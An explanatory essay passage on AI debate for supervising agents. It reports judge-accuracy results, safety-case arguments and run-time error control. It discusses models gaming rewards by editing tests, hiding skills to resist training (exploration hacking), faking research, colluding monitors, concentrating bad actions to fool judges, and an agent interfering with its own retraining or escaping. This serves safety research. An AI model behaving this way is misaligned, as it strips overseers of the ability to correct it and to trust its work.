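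In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, extended the same study to mathematics. Their measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. A judge who approved everything would be accurate 60.8% of the time if 60.8% of the answers were right, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.378. These are the scores:

| Task | Solver and judge | Answer alone | Answer and the solver's defence | Debate |
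|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
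| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues compare debate mainly with a baseline in which the judge hears the solver defend its own answer. Debate helped relative to that baseline in five of the eight rows. It did not help the weakest pair in programming or mathematics, or the gpt-oss pair in programming.

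Someone choosing a source of reward would naturally compare debate with a judge who sees only the answer. Debate was better by about 5 points or more in four rows. In the other four it was at most 1 point better, and for the weakest pair in mathematics it was 5 points worse. The gpt-oss pair in mathematics counts as a success in the first comparison only because the solver's defence had misled the judge.

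Where debate helped with puzzles and programming, it did so mostly by making the judge less likely to approve wrong answers. The rate of these approvals fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Preventing them matters more than preventing rejections of correct answers, which only withhold a reward, because rewarding a wrong answer reinforces it.

In a programming example from Elasky and colleagues, the task was to build a tree of $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number $s$. The proposed program treated a request as impossible only if $s$ was less than $n$, but the smallest achievable total is $2n-1$. A judge working alone traced the sample cases and approved the program. The critic pointed out the correct minimum and suggested trying $n=3$ and $s=3$, where the total must be at least 5. The judge worked through this case and rejected the program.

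In another case, the program was wrong only when $n=0$, and the critic correctly identified this error. The judge, the smaller gpt-oss model, made a table of checks and wrote in the row for $n=0$ that the code treated zero as a special case. The code had no such special case, but the judge dismissed the objection with high confidence.

The second judge's behaviour was typical of its pairing. Elasky and colleagues checked how often judges had worked through the answer themselves in a sample of correct verdicts. For gpt-oss, the share fell from 82% when the judge heard only the solver to 31% when it also heard a critic, so adding a critic can lead a judge that already skips some of this work to skip more of it. In the three puzzle and programming pairings where debate helped, the share with a critic was at least 91%.

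But even the better judges relied heavily on the critic. Their scores were within 3 points of the critic's, and Elasky and colleagues suspect that much of the judging was rubber-stamping. When the critic was wrong, the judges usually did far worse, although those questions were probably harder too. An agent trained on rewards from such a judge has to do very little beyond getting past the critic.

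The critic's first statement produced almost all of the benefit. The judges in the three successful puzzle and programming pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when later rebuttals were removed. One answer, one critique and one verdict seem to be enough for labelling, which would greatly reduce the computation needed to debate an agent's actions.

One reader made the fair objection that a critic who may freely agree is more like the judge's assistant than an opponent. The study shows that honest criticism can help a weak judge, but it doesn't test what happens when one side is determined to mislead.

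### Does the opponent need training as well?

Training two players together is slower and harder than training one. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate by three quarters to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver to solve problems. Using an existing model as a fixed critic would be much simpler.

The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in 2026 with finished answers. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. The researchers then imitated training by selecting the solutions that did best with the judge, without changing the model's weights. This was cheaper than training, but each question still took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500.

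On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy even as the scores rose. Adding a critique reversed this. Using the most damaging of ten critiques instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference, so an untrained critic seemed sufficient. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs.

Kenton and colleagues found the opposite. In their preliminary runs, results with a fixed critic were similar to or worse than those with no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The findings likely differ because choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions gives a model little opportunity to exploit a critic's blind spots, while a long training run lets it learn what the critic never catches and use that on every problem. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its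 method can't detect tricks of this kind, and its main tests used only 28 questions. For training an agent, the result from real training seems safer to rely on, even though it is preliminary.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) reported in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that training the debaters can also make the judge more accurate. Their debaters argued over questions about a text and had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. The judge was again evaluating answers rather than actions.

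Training both players can also fail completely. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on reading-comprehension questions, using the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks the estimate it judges most wrong, and the debate continues from that claim. In theory, this protocol rewards honesty if both sides play well.

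The players settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory, which describes the best possible play, and training, which may never reach it. They say scale alone doesn't explain the failure. The general point is sound, and Irving and colleagues made a similar one in 2018. But the models had only a billion parameters, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and the prover's weights changed at most 20 times, so the experiment can't show whether stronger models would fail too. Guan and Hou note that Buhl and colleagues proposed this kind of training without trying it, so a larger test would be valuable.

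### From answers to actions

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a language-model agent on debate verdicts about its individual actions. Elasky and colleagues list debates about the records of coding agents as future work. In some of the nearest experiments, MONA's agents and several web agents learned from approval of their steps, but without debate. Another, *No One Monitor Fits All*, compares ways to watch agents for misbehaviour. It includes debate, but for monitoring rather than training, and finds no method that is best for every model and task.

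Kenton and colleagues expect debate training to matter for agents because undetected cheating might shape how they behave more generally. A coding agent that edits the tests instead of fixing the program gets a high reward if nobody notices. If this happens often enough, the agent might pick up a general attitude that the ends justify the means. A critic that catches the edit would prevent the reward. They add that this works only if both debaters are trying to win, so training should begin before the models are misaligned enough to collude. The argument is plausible, but their experiments used mathematics problems with no tests for the solver to edit, so they could not observe this kind of cheating.

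Debate may help more with supervising agents than it did with mathematics. It has tended to do better when the judge lacks facts that the debaters can reveal. Agents' actions usually depend on such facts, whereas a judge who reads a mathematical solution already has everything needed to check it. Looking up one line of a job schedule is also far easier than checking a proof.

A critic in a mathematics debate only has to think, but a critic of the storage deletion has to find the job schedule, which takes time, tools and access to the company's systems. If it doesn't look, it has no evidence and can only try to sway the judge with emphasis, such as bold type and capital letters. Training will reward that emphasis if the judge responds to it.

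Kenton and colleagues could detect cheating because every problem had a known answer, and that would be the hardest part to replace. For an agent that cuts cloud bills, researchers could build a simulated company in which they know what every disk is for. They could train one agent on a judge's verdicts without a debate, another on verdicts after a debate, and a third on the size of the bill. Then they could run the simulation forward three months and measure both the money saved and the number of failed restore jobs.

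## The argument from mostly correct verdicts to a safe agent

Even an agent that did well in such a simulation would sometimes take a bad action that the judge approves. Buhl and colleagues ask when an agent like this is still safe to use. Their paper sketches a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. They don't think anyone could make this argument convincingly with current techniques, and they wrote the sketch partly to find out what is missing.

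### A sealed data centre and four claims

The agent is the AI researcher described earlier. It works in an offline data centre that the developers reset after each run, and debate covers both its actions and its finished paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. A second copy of the system answers the developers' questions but can't run code, and it would need a similar safety case of its own. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions about values and assume that the system is only slightly better than people at research.

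Their argument makes four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, meaning that neither debater could do much better by playing differently.
2. At any such equilibrium, at most a small fraction of the agent's outputs, $\varepsilon'$, are wrong.
3. Continued training while the agent is at work keeps the fraction below a slightly higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent that is wrong no more often than $\varepsilon$ can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

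An action counts as wrong if the true answer to the approval question is no. According to the first three claims, most of the agent's actions are right, and according to the fourth, this is enough to make the agent safe.

### Claim 1: training has reached an equilibrium

When a debater stops improving, it may have found the best way to play, or it may just be stuck. Buhl and colleagues point to fast methods for finding equilibria in games small enough to write out as a table, but a debate in words is too large to write out that way. They think training is most likely to go wrong through *exploration hacking*, though they call this mostly a hunch. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying some behaviour so that training can't reinforce it.

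Training can reward only what a model tries. In the update rule given earlier, the weights move in proportion to $v - b$, the verdict minus the average verdict. If the agent does the same thing every time it reaches a certain situation, its verdict there always equals the average and the weights don't move. Similarly, if a critic knows a good objection to a certain kind of deletion but never raises it, the judge can't reward the objection, so training never teaches the critic to use it. This looks the same as an equilibrium to the developers, because the rewards have stopped rising.

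*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can resist training in this way after researchers fine-tune them to underperform. Leading models can reason about doing so but rarely do it unprompted. Other models could detect the resistance from the outputs alone, and training on examples of good work quickly restored the hidden skill. But developers may have no such examples for work that people can't do themselves.

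Other evidence suggests that models reason about how training will affect them. According to *Training Agents on the Aftermath of Their Actions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models sometimes adjust their behavior because of how it will influence later versions, which they in some cases describe as their future selves. A model that reasons this way could protect a bad goal as easily as a good one. OpenAI has found that, late in training, some models reason so elaborately about tests and rewards that researchers struggle to tell whether a model thinks it is in training.

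None of this shows a model successfully steering its own training. Bronson Schoen of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research doubts that today's models pursue hidden long-term plans, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, but he adds that a model with such a plan could look just like one that merely games its tests. Good behaviour in training is therefore weaker evidence for claim 1 than it seems.

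Buhl and colleagues want *exploration guarantees*, evidence that a model isn't missing large rewards because it left something untried. They have several ideas but no working method. One is to freeze the first debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent, Bob. If Bob can't reduce her reward much, she probably wasn't holding back. This works only if Bob is trying to win, and if he is a copy of Alice, he might have the same reason to hold back. Another is to have a trusted model make many attempts and check whether the best one beats the trained debater.

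One commenter on UK AISI's forum version argued that a complete solution would be almost as hard as alignment itself. Suppose an AI knows a password of 12 random lower-case letters, which people could check in a second. There are about $10^{17}$ possibilities, so training will never come across the right one by chance and can't reward the AI for revealing it. Ruling out every secret of this kind means getting the AI to share anything it knows that people could verify. The commenter thought handling some cases at limited capability levels was very doable. That may be enough for this agent, since Buhl and colleagues assume it is only slightly superhuman, but the guarantee would have to be renewed as models improve.

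### Claim 2: the agent is mostly right at equilibrium

Buhl and colleagues use as a standard the answers we would get if a judge ruled on every branch of a full tree of arguments, like the one for the vacation question, although this would take too much work to do in practice. They divide claim 2 into two parts, that debate gives nearly the same answers as judging the full tree, and that judging the full tree would nearly always give true answers.

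Obfuscated arguments threaten the first part. In the earlier example, Alice claims that a huge number is prime and Bob knows she is wrong, but he can't find the range of numbers that contains a factor. Prover-estimator debate makes Bob's job easier because he only has to give a probability that each of Alice's smaller claims is true. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong and in which direction.

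Suppose there are ten ranges, exactly one contains a factor, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob gives each of Alice's ten claims a 90% chance of being true, but maintains that one of them is false. Alice can bet that one of his figures is too high. She has a one in ten chance of picking the false claim and gaining 0.9, and otherwise she loses 0.1. On average she gains nothing, so an argument whose flaw nobody can find no longer wins.

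But Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a true argument. The protocol therefore needs arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a chance $\delta$ of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance $s\delta$ of changing, where $s$ is fairly small. For ten claims that must all be true, $s$ is 10, because ten separate 10% doubts can add up to certainty that something is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies favour. The claim that most studies favour it has an $s$ of only 4.

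The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are true, so an agent judged this way might get approval for very few deletions. The case for deleting a volume fails if even one job needs it.

The protocol's main theorem also shows how much claim 1 has to deliver. (An early version of the theorem contained an error, since corrected.) If the debaters can answer all the smaller claims and their arguments are stable, the first debater is right on more than $1 - 5\beta$ of questions at equilibrium. But training has to bring the debaters' payoffs within

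$$\frac{\beta}{s^{\,d+1}}$$

of the best they could get, where $d$ is the number of levels into which the argument divides. For an error rate of one in 1,000, $\beta$ is 0.0002. If $s$ is 4 and there are five levels, training has to come within about one 20-millionth of the largest payoff in a round. Proofs like this seldom give the best possible figures, so real training might get away with much less. Still, no existing test could show that a debater was that close, and Guan and Hou's small models never learned useful play at all.

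The theorem is also about an average over the questions used in training, so it could hold even if the debaters were wrong every time about some uncommon kind of question.

Even if debate does match the enormous exercise, some good judgement, such as research taste, may not survive it, because people can't defend it step by step. Buhl and colleagues accept that this would reduce the range of questions debate can answer. They are more worried about false claims that do survive. For instance, a debater might show that a volume is "unused" in the sense that no machine is attached to it, then argue that the company can delete it because it is "unused" in the sense that no job needs it. A judge who sees only one of these steps would find nothing wrong. Debaters could expose the trick if they could question each other about earlier statements, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include this.

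The judges may also be wrong. Random mistakes should mostly cancel out over a long training run, but debaters could exploit a consistent mistake. Buhl and colleagues propose testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where the answers are known, though judges who do well there might do worse elsewhere. They also suggest letting debaters block the kinds of questions that people usually get wrong. A model that imitates the human judges could also deliberately misrepresent their judgments.

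A commenter on UK AISI's post worried that debaters would lead judges into questions nobody has considered before, where human judgement is least reliable. Irving replied that people could tell where Newton's theory had passed its tests long before anyone had relativity to replace it. In the same way, debaters might show that a question lies beyond the range in which people are reliable, even if nobody can answer it, and the system could then decline to answer. Irving accepted that this limits what people could use the system for. Refusing such questions would be a poor defence in a world where only those who use the AI's full knowledge can compete.

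### Claim 3: the agent stays mostly right at work

Claim 3 depends on Buhl and colleagues continuing the debates and retraining while the agent is at work. If the work changes, the agent may do badly for a while, but retraining on the verdicts then corrects it.

This is acceptable only if the developers can afford the mistakes made in the meantime. Paul Christiano, in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), calls a setting *low-stakes* if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. The aim in such a setting is to keep the total loss, compared with a perfectly well-behaved agent, to something of the order of

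$$\rho k \sqrt{T}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the largest loss any one decision could cause if all the later decisions were good, $k$ is the number of decisions the agent makes before it is trained on the current one, and $T$ is the total number of decisions. If a bad decision costs at most \$1, $k$ is 100 and the agent makes a million decisions, the total loss is about \$100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions it is about \$1 million, or 1 cent per decision. The average loss falls because the agent keeps learning.

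Mathematicians can prove this bound for *convex* problems, in which training can't get stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so the proof doesn't cover it. Christiano replies that training's failure to find the best model holds back well-behaved and badly behaved models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training could find. He considers this a heuristic argument and would change his mind if experiments contradicted it.

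The bound also assumes perfect rewards. When debate supplies them, some verdicts are wrong and more training doesn't help, because it reinforces whatever the judge wrongly approves. Buhl and colleagues therefore give a longer version:

$$\rho k \sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T.$$

The new term grows in proportion to the number of decisions. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and the figures above, it adds only $1,000 over the first million decisions. It exceeds the first term after about 10 billion decisions. After that, the average loss per decision can't be expected to fall much below a tenth of a cent.

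An irreversible action makes the bound useless. Suppose the agent that cuts cloud bills could destroy records that would cost $100,000 to reconstruct. Then $\rho$ is at least $100,000, and even if the developers retrain the agent after every decision, the bound for 10,000 decisions is $10 million, far more than the agent could save.

### Claim 4: the setting tolerates the remaining errors

Let $Z$ be the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome. Buhl and colleagues consider three such outcomes: false research, malicious code hidden in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the data centre. They work through only the first. To make a false paper convincing, the agent might have to fake data, adjust the analysis to match, and conceal both. The paper would then have to pass its own debates.

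Suppose one verdict in 1,000 wrongly approves a bad action, and that these errors are independent. The chance of at least one in a run of 1,000 actions is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%.$$

So most runs contain a bad action that the judge approved. In the data centre this may be tolerable. If sabotage takes ten bad actions, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million, and the reset stops them from accumulating across runs. Without the reset, the agent would accumulate ten bad actions on average over ten runs, with about a 54% chance of reaching at least ten.

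For the agent deleting storage volumes, $Z$ may be 1. If it deletes 1,000 volumes, there is a 63% chance that at least one deletion destroys something the company needs. The risk might still be worth taking if the company can pay to reconstruct the records, since the deletions save $480,000 a year in total ($480 each) and the expected loss is $100,000. But if the records are irreplaceable and the company can't operate without them, the savings come nowhere near justifying the risk. Retraining the agent would make another such deletion less likely but wouldn't restore the records.

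The figure of one in nine million depends entirely on independence. An agent that wants to do harm can wait for an occasion when it expects to fool the judge, and then take all its bad actions together. It could behave perfectly in nine runs out of ten and take ten bad actions in the tenth, and its average would still be one in 1,000:

| Bad actions needed, $Z$ | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance with the same average |
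|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 20% |
| 10 | 1 in 9 million | 10% |

Buhl and colleagues treat each error as the worst action available, as if the agent were plotting. But they propose to support this part of the argument by calculating the expected number of bad actions, which is the same in both columns of the table. To rule out the case in the last column, developers would need a limit on errors within each run, or a much larger $Z$.

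The time between updates matters too. If $Z$ is 10 and the developers retrain the agent every 100 actions, an agent that suddenly turned against them could finish its sabotage before the first correction, even if the debates caught every bad action. The debates on the finished paper would then be the only defence. Another problem is that harm can build up from individually acceptable steps, none of which counts towards $Z$.

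In the discussion of UK AISI's post, one of its authors agreed that claim 4 is the weakest part of the argument. The author was especially concerned that the set-up might not hold, because the agent could persuade staff to relax it or interfere with its own retraining. The team had spent less time on this claim because they hope eventually to cover high-stakes settings, which would need a different argument. One of their ideas is to debate several candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, which would rule out some bad ones. They expect this to be only a partial solution.

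Another way to handle irreversible actions is to let the agent ask for help before it acts. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that an agent with access to a mentor can learn to do well even where some mistakes are permanent and nobody can reset the environment. The agent must be able to apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Its total loss and its number of questions both grow more slowly than the time it spends working, so it needs help less and less often. This approach suits the storage example, where the owner of the quarterly job knows whether it still runs, but it suits superhuman research less well because debate is meant for questions that no mentor knows the answer to.

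### Controlling the error rate at run time

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how developers trained the agent or on whether its errors are independent. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe baseline such as doing nothing, and gives each one a usefulness score, $U$. A group of weaker overseers also scores them. The penalty for an action, $\Delta$, is the total difference between the overseers' scores for that action and their scores for the baseline. The system picks the action with the highest value of

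$$U - \lambda \Delta,$$

where $\lambda$ sets how cautious it is. After each action, someone observes the loss, $\ell$, which is 1 if the action was bad and 0 if it wasn't, and the system adjusts its caution:

$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda + \eta\,(\ell - \alpha).$$

The target, $\alpha$, is the rate of bad actions that the developers will accept, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5%, one bad action raises $\lambda$ by as much as 19 good ones lower it. If more than 5% of actions are bad, $\lambda$ rises until the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, and the system chooses the baseline every time. The agent then takes no more bad actions until $\lambda$ comes down again, so the long-run rate can't stay above the target, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

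The paper tests the method on 300 programming tasks. An agent wrote three solutions to each task, and about half the time the researchers told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. The least thorough served as the baseline. Ten copies of a smaller model acted as overseers, each seeing the solution and a few random files from the project:

| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Tasks solved |
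|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rates stayed close to the targets, but with a target of 5%, the system kept only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that the thorough solutions could have added. Debate might reduce this loss. The method has to be very cautious when overseers can barely tell a harmful action from the baseline, and a critic who finds the quarterly job in the schedule would make the difference obvious.

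The method also requires someone to find out which actions were bad. The researchers knew because they had asked for the flaws. In the storage example, the company would find out when the restore job failed. The guarantee still holds if this delay has a limit, but the agent may take many more bad actions before the system reacts. If nobody ever notices the missing records, the system counts the deletion as a success and becomes slightly less cautious.

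Most importantly, the method controls the rate of bad actions, so with a target of one in 1,000, it would accept one disastrous deletion in every 1,000 actions. The paper describes it as less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. In a discussion started by Zach Stein-Perlman, one participant argued that using debate to catch a few catastrophic actions amounts to having one untrusted model monitor another, so the two might collude. On this view, such actions need other safeguards.
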